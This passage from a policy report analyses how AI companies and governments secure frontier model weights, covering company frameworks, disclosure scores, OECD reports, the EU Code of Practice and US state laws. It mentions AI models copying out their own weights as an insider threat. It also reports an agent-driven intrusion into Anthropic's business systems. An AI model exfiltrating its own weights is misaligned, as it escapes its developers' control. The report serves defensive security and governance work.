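Named levels are no more consistent than numbered ones. At "High", Microsoft describes the attackers its security should stop, OpenAI requires six kinds of practice, and Meta limits access to a core team. Companies also differ in what triggers each level, so two of them could test the same model, agree on exactly what it could do and still put it at different levels.

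### Can a company lower its own bar?

A company can avoid a security level it has set for itself in several ways. It can amend its framework, as Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026. It can use an exception in the framework, such as Google DeepMind's right to judge lower security adequate or Meta's condition that protections be commercially practicable. It can also decide that a model has not reached the threshold for that level, a decision that often rests on judgement, as Google DeepMind acknowledges.

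Most of the people who make these decisions work for the company. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards for a model, executives approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The GovAI post criticizes Google DeepMind for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

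Companies also raise the security levels they set for themselves, most clearly in Google DeepMind's move from Level 2 to 2+. The framework gives no indication that anyone outside the company forced the change. A fixed standard agreed in 2024 might have kept Level 2 in place for longer.

The companies' main reason for flexibility is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence. Google DeepMind similarly thinks that its recommended security levels will do little good unless the whole field applies them. The companies also argue that research is moving too quickly for fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic has found "overly rigid".

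The argument from competition applies to theft when several companies have equally dangerous models. If one company guards its weights poorly, a thief will steal those, so expensive security at the others prevents little harm. The argument does not hold for a company whose model is well ahead, because no comparable model is easier to steal. Anthropic partly allows for this. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

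Even so, Anthropic's new position is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that the commitments let a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did at length. If that is right, a company can revise even its promise to stop. A signatory could then remove weight security from its framework entirely, explain why, and still have kept its word, as long as it continued to spend something on insider safeguards.

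## Can outsiders tell whether the promise is kept?

Outsiders mostly can't tell. Anyone can look up which companies describe how they protect their weights, and researchers have scored those descriptions. But the descriptions may not match what a company does, since it can list a measure that it barely uses and leave out others that it relies on.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Researchers began scoring company policies around the time of the first AI summit, at Bletchley. In 2023, *Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, compared the policies with practices the British government had recommended before the summit, one group of which concerned model weights. The paper compared only documents, so a company could do well just by writing a good policy. A year after the first White House commitments, MIT Technology Review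 asked the original seven signatories what they had done about each promise, and six replied.

Wang and colleagues carried out a much fuller check in 2025. They split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the promises' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

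Two of the researchers independently made all 480 decisions and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so this rate was roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were ambiguous.

Three of the indicators concern weights, and the criteria are fairly strict:

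| Indicator | What earned the point | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for weights | Controls that protect the weights specifically | General good practice in cloud or network security |
| Insider threat detection | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | A programme with no stated link to them |
| Limited access | Only staff whose role requires it can reach the weights | Limits on access to data or code |

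Across all eight promises, the companies averaged about 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83.3%. On weight security the average was 17%, the lowest for any promise. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two of the three available points, Amazon and Google earned one, and the other 11 companies earned none.

Only Anthropic had documented an insider threat programme. It missed the point for limited access because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to weights. OpenAI earned that point by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence from the company of an insider threat programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers but had not made clear that it used such a programme for its own AI systems.

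### Is the average 17% or 23%?

The study's tables yield two different averages for weight security, and Palantir accounts for the difference. Sixteen companies with three indicators each could earn a total of 48 points. In the summary table, three companies have two points each and two more have one each, for a total of 8 points, or 16.7%.

In the company-by-company tables, however, Palantir passes all three indicators by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it was not a frontier model developer. Those three points bring the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and reduce the number of companies with no points from 11 to 10.

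The 17% figure fits the evidence better, since a default pass contains no information about security. Leaving Palantir out would be better still. Companies that publish their weights should arguably be left out too. By the end of 2024, Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI had published the weights of leading models, and all four scored zero.

| Method | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir scores zero | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
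| Palantir passes by default | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| Palantir left out | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |
| Palantir and the four publishers left out | 8 of 33 | 24.2% |

None of these methods rescues the result. Even the kindest, which ignores the period before a model's publication, leaves three-quarters of the points unearned.

### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. They acknowledge that the companies had not promised to report publicly on weight security, and that some may have kept quiet for security reasons.

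The method can overrate weak security and underrate strong security. BadgeCo, the invented company where 120 engineers can read the weights, could truthfully publish a page saying that it logs access to the weights, reviews the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff, and limits access to people whose jobs require it. That page might well earn all three points. VaultCo, with its guards, isolated servers and two-person approvals, would score zero if it published nothing.

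Eight of the actual signatories had published accounts of how they were keeping their promises, but these were often too general to help. One company wrote that "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which adds almost nothing to the promise's heading. Wang and colleagues were more impressed by an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments alongside what it has done.

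The scores are also dated. The cut-off fell about six weeks before the Seoul signatories' deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, some of which list insiders as a threat. The average would probably be higher if someone repeated the exercise today, but it would be hard to know how much of the rise came from better security and how much from companies publishing more about it.

### The OECD's questionnaire

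The OECD launched its reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code on 7 February 2025. Any organisation that develops, deploys or provides advanced AI can fill in the questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. Weight security comes up in question 2g of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which has five parts:

- How does the organisation assess cybersecurity risks and act on them?
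- How does it protect its most valuable secrets, for example by limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and keep weights, servers and data in an "appropriately secure environment"?
- How does it manage vulnerabilities?
- How often does it review its security measures?
- Does it have an insider threat detection programme?

No White House signatory had to answer this much in public. The questions cover all the main subjects of Action 6, and readers would see if the company left one blank.

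But the OECD copied the Code's vague wording as well as its subjects. Physical security appears only in the phrase "cyber/physical security", so it is still unclear whether software protections alone are enough. Companies also answer for all five parts in one open text box. The OECD provides a yes-or-no field for whether a company uses incident reports, but not for whether it has an insider programme.

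The fourth part is the best of the five because readers can compare answers like "every month" and "every two years". The OECD could have asked for more facts of this kind, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether one person can copy them alone.

Organisations confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then lists them as participants, but stresses that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

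### What the companies answered

Twenty organisations took part in the reports the OECD published in April 2025. Some were advisory, research or educational institutions with little reason to hold frontier weights. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu (OECD, 2025).

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five parts of 2g with one sentence, which refers readers to two sections of the company's Transparency Hub, including one called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the report itself, Anthropic does not answer even the yes-or-no question of whether it has an insider threat programme. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards.

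Referring readers to a website is reasonable for a company with several overlapping commitments, since it has to update only one page, but it is less helpful to anyone comparing companies. The OECD's copy is dated, so it shows what a company claimed in April 2025, whereas the company can edit its site at any time. The report came out a month before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, so it does not cover how those worked in practice.

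Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives more detail, describing round-the-clock monitoring of the company's products, services and infrastructure, with "a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse". Google also writes that it develops, trains, tests and stores its frontier models within its own infrastructure. This is relevant to physical security because readers at least know who is responsible for the machines, but they can't learn from this how many people can get near them or what happens if someone brings a phone.

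The sentence about Google's insider team also shows how easily the earlier scores could have been different. At the end of 2024, Google had one point out of three for weight security. If it had published the same sentence four months earlier, Wang and colleagues might have given it a second point, raising its score from 33% to 67%, even if its security was the same on both dates.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes restricted environments for testing models before release. Only authorised users can enter them, and OpenAI logs and monitors activity in them. The report also names an outside company, SpecterOps, that helps OpenAI simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Naming the tester is useful because governments or customers then know whom to ask. The report does not give the results, and readers can't tell from it whether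 the testers were asked to try to reach a weight file or whether they ever did.

### How much can readers compare?

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), which presents its findings as preliminary. According to the OECD's announcement, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their models, and larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices.

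That last finding may be right, but large companies also have more people to write reports. It is difficult to separate good security from good documentation when the evidence is what companies write about themselves. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The six highest scores went to the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the biggest developers.

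Outside readers have found the reports hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes part of the wide variation between them to their unstructured form. In its review, the American research institute Brookings credits the flexible format with attracting a diverse group of participants, but finds that it limits comparison and leaves it unclear who the reports are for.

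In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework, which is shorter and meant especially to bring in small and medium-sized companies. By then, the first round had produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Organisations had until 1 September 2026 to submit reports for the next analysis. More participants would be welcome, but twice as many free-text reports would be harder to compare. For weight security, asking the ten or so companies with the most dangerous models a few fixed questions would probably achieve more than adding another hundred participants.

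### Independent ratings

Independent ratings have the same problem with evidence. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collects company statements on how they report serious incidents. It covers, for example, an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, signed by members of the Frontier Model Forum including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an agreement might help one company warn another about a thief. But the indicator measures reporting, and a company could report every incident promptly even if its weights were easy to steal.

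*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, estimates security more directly, putting frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's SL3. That level is enough to disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not attackers with greater resources. If that is right, the leading companies are considerably more secure than their pledges require.

A guess at one security level for the whole group is useful, but it can't show which company lags. Whether a company meets SL3 also depends on facts outsiders rarely see, such as whether engineers can read the weights directly and how often guards sweep the building.

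### Cathedral gets into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, outsiders learned a little about Anthropic's defences from a test by Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Cathedral set AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they reached the sales, human resources and IT systems.

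The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen a limited set of internal information, but said model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

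Anthropic accused the security start-up of exaggerating the intrusion's implications for national security. Both companies have a stake in the dispute, since the start-up benefits from a dramatic finding about a famous company and Anthropic benefits if customers regard the intrusion as minor.

The public has only Anthropic's word that Cathedral did not reach its model weights. The claim is plausible, because Crónica Viva doesn't list weights among the things Cathedral reached, and a company that had got to them would have had every reason to announce it. The incident is therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke its promise to protect its weights. It may even be mild evidence that Anthropic keeps them well apart from its office software.

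Still, the incident revealed facts that no company had to include in an OECD report. The agents took less than half a day to get in. They used flaws in software that Anthropic had bought from others, a weakness that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called a huge problem for everyone. Anthropic's monitoring caught part of the activity, but it is unclear how much it missed before Cathedral got in touch. A company can describe its vendor reviews and monitoring at length without showing readers how well they would work against a real intruder.

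The stolen salaries, meeting transcripts and private messages could also help a foreign intelligence service recruit an engineer as an insider. They could show who earns less than their colleagues, who has complained about a manager and who works closely with the team that runs the servers. A break-in at the human resources department could be the first step towards stealing the weights, even if its systems have no connection to those that store the weights.

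None of this would have changed Anthropic's score in the Wang study, which was among the three highest for weight security. The study counts only what companies publish about themselves, and its three indicators cover weights and insider programmes but not office software.

A test that the company has agreed to is a better check than an uninvited break-in, because it can target the weights themselves and limit what the testers may read. An uninvited break-in reveals whatever the intruder happens to find, and most thieves don't report what they found. It also exposes employees' private information, and a company can reasonably object to it.

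### What can a company safely publish?

Wang and colleagues accept that companies have a fair reason to keep some details secret, but argue that they could publish more without any loss of security. Their evidence is that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights. The argument is good but not conclusive. Anthropic thought it safe to mention an insider programme, and OpenAI thought it safe to describe its access system, but either could have misjudged the risk, and a smaller company might have weaknesses that the same disclosure would expose. Still, most of the facts that outsiders need seem unlikely to help an attacker much.

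The useful distinction is between whether a protection exists and exactly how it works:

| Subject | Fairly safe to publish | Better shown to an auditor | Best kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The types of attacker the defences should stop | The detailed threat model | Known weaknesses not yet fixed |
| Access to weights | An upper limit on how many people can copy them | The access list, compared with job roles | Passwords and keys |
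| Insiders | Who the company screens and how often | Whether staff followed up past alerts | Evidence in open investigations |
| Buildings | Whether the protections cover rented data centres | Sweep logs and results of attempted entry | Guard rotas and camera positions |
| Incidents | Number and type, once the company has fixed the cause | Full reports, including what monitoring missed | Personal details of staff and victims |

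Publishing some items in the second column would embarrass a company more than it would help a thief. If 400 people can copy a company's most dangerous model, customers and governments have good reason to want to know, and a thief could guess that the number was high anyway. The company might also cut the number to 40 before publishing it, which would be one of the better outcomes of disclosure.

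Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they did for each promise. For model weights, the report would need to separate protections added since the commitment from those already in place. Otherwise a company could fill the report with old protections, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the promise had changed anything.

### What could an auditor confirm in private?

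An auditor with access to the company could settle many questions that cannot be settled from public documents. They could compare the access list with the staff directory and check whether people who changed jobs six months ago can still reach the weights. They could pick ten alerts from the insider programme and ask what happened to each. They could also visit a rented data centre and count the technicians who can touch the machines, including the landlord's employees whom the AI company has never met.

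An auditor can check most controls without seeing the weights, by reviewing logs and configuration files while a company employee operates the computer. An auditor with its own login would be another insider risk, and one that visits several AI companies would be an attractive target for spies.

The best check is to have testers try to steal a dummy file. The company could make the file as large as its real weights, store it under the same protections and give the testers an ordinary engineer's login. If they get the file out, the defences have failed, but the result is harder to interpret if they don't. If five testers fail in a month, a small team with limited time probably can't steal the weights, but a state with 100 specialists and a year to spend might still succeed. An auditor should therefore report how many people tried, for how long and with what access, rather than declare the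 weights secure.

Independence is a harder problem because a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor that reports bad news may lose next year's contract. Banks and listed companies have the same problem, but other rules partly make up for it, such as legal liability for auditors who sign false accounts. A government could also send its own testers, but it would have to persuade companies that the testing agency wouldn't keep what it found for its own use.

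The outside auditors that six American companies are hiring under the White House Accord could test weight security if someone added it to their brief. The public would need only one paragraph from them, giving the date of the test, the sites it covered, the attacker it imitated, whether the dummy file got out, and how many serious problems were still open afterwards. VaultCo's results would reflect well on it, but BadgeCo's testers would have the file on the first afternoon because the login they started with could already read it.

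## Are governments writing the same standard into codes and laws?

So far, only the European Union has specified which attackers AI companies must protect their model weights against, in a text tied to a law. California has put the old phrase about "unreleased" weights into a statute but lets each company decide how strongly to protect them. Britain has published general security rules for all AI systems. Japan and China mention weights only in guidance, and South Korea does not mention them in its AI law.

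### From the Hiroshima Code to the AI Act

The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market, to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules, suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" with "cyber and physical access controls", among other things.

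Most of this comes from Action 6 of the Hiroshima Code, which the G7 leaders published while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The legislators made one helpful change, replacing the G7's ambiguous "cyber/physical" with "cyber and physical". But this wording is in a recital, which only guides interpretation. The rule itself uses "adequate", which is no firmer than the word "robust" in the pledges.

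The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Independent experts led the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

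### The attackers a signatory has to plan for

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that specifies whom its defences should stop, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and anyone else the company expects to be a threat.

The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with major hacking infrastructure but no prior access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This is the same as RAND's OC3 criminal group, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. A signatory therefore has to prepare for the outside attackers of SL3, even though the commitment doesn't mention that label.

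The definition of insiders is broader than anything in the White House, G7 or Seoul texts. It covers senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, AI models that copy out their own weights, and accidental leaks. It has no exception for insiders who are especially skilled or backed by a government.

That could be awkward for Anthropic, which signed the Code. Its ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, and a senior researcher could easily be both. Anthropic therefore needs either a Security Goal that goes beyond ASL-3 or an argument that its other safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

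Under the Code, a company must defend against state attackers only if it expects them. The company also decides how reliably its defences must work, because the Code requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" under criteria the company sets itself. RAND's levels have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND gives numbers for an attacker's time and budget but says only that a system can "likely" stop the attack, without giving a probability.

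### Measures for weights, staff and buildings

An appendix to the Code lists security objectives, each paired with measures for reaching it. For model weights, which the Code calls parameters, these include:

- a register of every device and location where the company stores them
- an alert if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage
- encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
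- a check at least every six months of which people and programs have access
- limits on how much data can leave through the interfaces that staff use, and on how many people can bypass those interfaces
- access to data centres only for staff who need it, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices

The company guards against insiders by checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access the weights, training staff to recognise and report threats, and carrying out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the glossary does not define. It may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

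If the hypothetical BadgeCo signed this code, it would need to add background checks, the register, hardened interfaces and inspections of its rented data centre. It would also have to explain to the AI Office how its defences would stop a senior researcher who can already open the file.

The appendix still has gaps. It doesn't limit how many people can have direct access, whereas RAND suggests a maximum of 50 at SL3. It also doesn't require two people to approve a copy, although the NSA and its partner agencies had recommended two-person control a year earlier. It requires regular outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, which is hard for a company to admit.

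The Code is much clearer than the pledges about what "unreleased" means. Its appendix still refers to "unreleased model parameters", but Commitment 6 requires protection until the company makes them publicly available for download or securely deletes them, so a model that customers use through the company's servers is still covered after launch. The Code exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it could cause disputes when a closed model is worse than a downloadable one at most things and better at, say, hacking.

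Unlike the pledges, the Code also has companies report to a body with legal powers, the AI Office. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory normally sends the Office a report that sets out its Security Goal, its security measures and how those measures meet the goal. Only national security law can justify redactions. If someone steals the weights, the company should send an initial report within five days of learning of the theft. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

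### How SL3 entered the Code and left it

Two earlier drafts named RAND's security levels. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included SL3 in its security commitment, and the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept SL3 in a different form.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
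| Minimum strength | "In line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | "At least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | A goal the company writes, covering insiders and outside attackers like RAND's OC3 group |
| State attackers | SL4 encouraged if the company expects them | SL4 required if the company can reasonably foresee them | Part of the goal if the company expects them, with no level attached |
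| Listed measures | Required | Examples | Required unless the company achieves the same objective another way |
| Assets | Weights and other secrets, such as algorithmic insights | The same, with training data and code named | Weights |
| Role of RAND's report | Sets the level | Sets the level | One example of guidance a company can compare itself with |

The drafters said they specified a level in the second draft because respondents had asked for more concrete safeguards, and that they expected comments on that level. The comments they reported in March were about the measures, which some respondents found too prescriptive, so the third draft kept the level and turned the measures into examples.

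The final text has no such note, so the reason for dropping SL3 can only be inferred. Industry pushed for looser rules. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, industry groups complained throughout that the Code was too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters deferred too much to companies. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, as saying that model providers had "obtained important concessions", though he didn't say whether SL3 was one of them.

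There were also legitimate reasons to drop the label. RAND had warned that its levels were not a compliance regime, and using them would have tied a European code to a document that an American research institute could rewrite at any time. RAND renamed the weight levels in 2026, so a reference to "SL3" would already need explaining. SL3 would also have applied to every model with systemic risk, whereas the final text lets a company add protections in stages as its models become more capable.

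The change weakened the text less than it might seem. The description of the attacker is almost the same, and the list of measures is firmer than in the third draft. For example, the limit on how many people can reach the weights directly was in the second draft, was missing from the third draft's examples, and returned in the final version. The main loss is that a company that foresees an attack by a capable state no longer has to reach SL4, or any other level that an outsider could look up.

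The drafters also dropped algorithmic insights from the commitment, which was probably right. The drafts applied a scale designed for weights to know-how that people carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not publish a scale for such know-how until 2026. They found that casual conversations and conference talks, which encryption and limits on data output do nothing to stop, are among the main ways it leaks.

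### Signatures and enforcement

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers weights. Meta refused to sign and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to TechInformed, the list had no Chinese companies, so none of the three Chinese developers that made the Seoul promise about weights had made this stricter one.

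Meta still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says companies that don't sign the Code are expected to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's point by point. It adds that these companies may receive more requests for information. The Code could therefore be a benchmark even for a company that rejected it.

The Commission's FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as its example of something that could take signatories time to implement. The Commission promises to treat companies that do not fully comply at the start as acting in good faith, but the FAQ sets no deadline for full compliance.

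The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can now demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

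This puts the AI Office in a much stronger position than the White House or the Seoul organisers ever were, but it has to keep companies' reports confidential, so it could reject a weak Security Goal and have the company fix it without the public finding out. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, call the Code the first major attempt to turn broad safety principles into enforceable measures, and argue that its success will depend on political will and on the institutions that enforce it. Companies can withdraw their signatures from the Code at any time, although the Act would still bind them.

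### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework on catastrophic risk and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

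The White House phrase from 2023 is now in state law, along with its main ambiguity. The Act defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased", so a company could argue that its duty to describe its security ends when the model goes on sale, and the clause does not rule that out. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to meet this law, also uses "unreleased".

The clause improves on the Seoul text in some ways. "Internal or external parties" clearly includes employees, and "modification" covers someone who tampers with a model without taking it. But the clause does not mention physical security or specify any measures, and it does not distinguish between the threat from an intern and the threat from a foreign intelligence service.

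The Act has force because companies must follow the frameworks they publish. If VaultCo's framework promises guards, isolated servers and a second person's approval for each copy, and VaultCo then stops requiring the approvals, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. BadgeCo, if it earned enough to be covered, could promise only to check its access logs monthly and easily do so. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vaguer.

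The California legislature intends the Act to create more transparency, according to the copy archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Companies must also review their frameworks every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that companies may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Weight security could fall under all three, so it is likely to be among the least detailed parts of any published framework.

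California's Act also requires developers to report theft later than the EU does. It treats the theft of weights as a reportable critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A company whose model was stolen would have to tell the EU's AI Office within about five days, but it might never have to tell California if nobody was hurt.

### New York starts stricter and moves towards California

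New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with stronger provisions on weights than SB 53. The bill called for reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to a model, including by sophisticated actors, and did not limit them to unreleased models. A theft of weights could be reportable before anyone was hurt, if it showed that the risk of serious harm had grown.

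Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, preferred the New York approach for this reason. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that RAISE would give the public recourse against companies that failed to take reasonable precautions, including cybersecurity protections. A court could find BadgeCo's security unreasonable under such a rule even if BadgeCo had kept every promise.

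Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53, with a start date of 1 January 2027. The amendments therefore very probably included SB 53's clause on "unreleased" weights. If so, New York gave up better text to match California. Companies benefit from having one set of rules to follow, but New York's law would then do little to raise the standard for weights.

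### Britain's baseline

The British government instead wrote security rules for AI in general. Its technology department, DSIT, began consulting on a voluntary code on 15 May 2024, six days before the Seoul Commitments came out. DSIT planned from the start to use the code as the basis for a global standard.

The final version of the UK's code of practice for AI cyber security appeared on 31 January 2025. AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) summarises its contents, which include security training for staff, secure design, threat assessment, protection of AI assets, testing and safe disposal of data. The code briefly covers model weights, which developers should protect proportionately where they could be confidential. It does not specify what that protection involves or which attackers to expect.

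The code's broad audience explains a lot of this. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes the scenarios in the accompanying guide, which range from an organisation that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model to a company that develops its own large model and sells access to it. A rule that suits both can't require much of the model developer, even though only the developer has weights that a foreign government would want.

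ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the British code in April 2025 and has since turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223. Other countries can adopt it, which makes it the closest thing so far to an international standard for AI security. But it sets the same minimum requirements for everyone, with no stricter ones for more dangerous models. A frontier developer could fully meet it and still be at about SL2.

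In its response to the consultation, DSIT also promised binding rules that would build on the Seoul Commitments. Those rules would be a better place for weight security requirements, because they would apply to the companies whose model weights are worth stealing.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not mention model weights and carries no penalties. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business refer developers of advanced systems to the G7's Hiroshima Code. Japanese developers who follow the guidelines therefore have the Code's text on physical security and insider threats, but nothing more specific.

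South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks over the model's life. The act does not mention weights, insiders or physical security, although two Korean companies signed the Seoul pledge, which includes a promise about weights.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, deal mostly with content, training data and users' rights, and don't mention protecting weights. A government-backed safety framework from 2024 lists the theft of a model's parameters among the risks of AI, but it is only guidance.

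China has had a graded security standard for years. Under its multi-level protection scheme, network operators must assign each system a level based on the harm a compromise would cause, and then meet the requirements for that level. The national standard behind the scheme describes the attacker for each of the first four levels: an individual with few resources at level 1, a small outside group at level 2, an organised group with considerable resources at level 3, and a hostile state or equivalent organisation at level 4.

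This closely resembles RAND's design, and it is compulsory. It also includes rules on staff and physical premises that become stricter at each level. But it was not written for AI, and no rule assigns frontier weights to a particular level. A Chinese developer could put the servers that hold its weights at level 2 or level 3, depending on how it and the authorities judged the likely harm.

### Same words, similar measures, different strength

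| Text | Asset | Attacker named | Insiders | Physical security | Graded levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weights, until anyone can download them | Ten professionals with €1 million; insiders; others the company expects | Background checks, training, integrity tests | Restricted sites and regular inspections | No, one minimum |
| California, SB 53 | "Unreleased model weights" | "Internal or external parties" | Covered, with no measures | Not mentioned | No |
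| New York, bill of June 2025 | The developer's frontier models | Sophisticated actors | Not named | Named, with no detail | No |
| UK code and ETSI standard | AI systems, with a brief mention of weights | None | General staff training | No specific rule for weights | No, one baseline |
| Japan, business guidelines | As in the Hiroshima Code | None | As in the Hiroshima Code | As in the Hiroshima Code | No |
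| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Weights not mentioned | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| China, protection scheme | Computer systems; weights not mentioned | From individuals to hostile states | General staff rules, by level | Rules by level | Yes |

Governments are adopting similar wording. Phrases from the White House and the G7 now appear in the EU's law and code, California's statute and Japan's guidelines. But similar wording can have different meanings. In Europe, model weights count as "unreleased" until the public can download them, while in California they may count as unreleased only until the model launches.

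Security measures are converging too, among the governments that list any. The EU's appendix and the 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners both include restricted access to weights, encryption with keys held in special hardware, and testing defenses by trying to break in. RAND recommends much the same measures. This agreement means more than the shared phrases do, because security specialists had reasons for each measure. But it is far from complete. The EU's appendix includes background checks but omits two-person control, while the NSA guidance includes two-person control but has little on vetting. California and South Korea list no security measures.

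Governments have not converged on how much security to require. Among the texts written for AI, only the EU's sets a minimum level of attacker to defend against in terms specific enough for two readers to agree on what it means. A company can comply with SB 53 at any level of security, as long as it describes that level.

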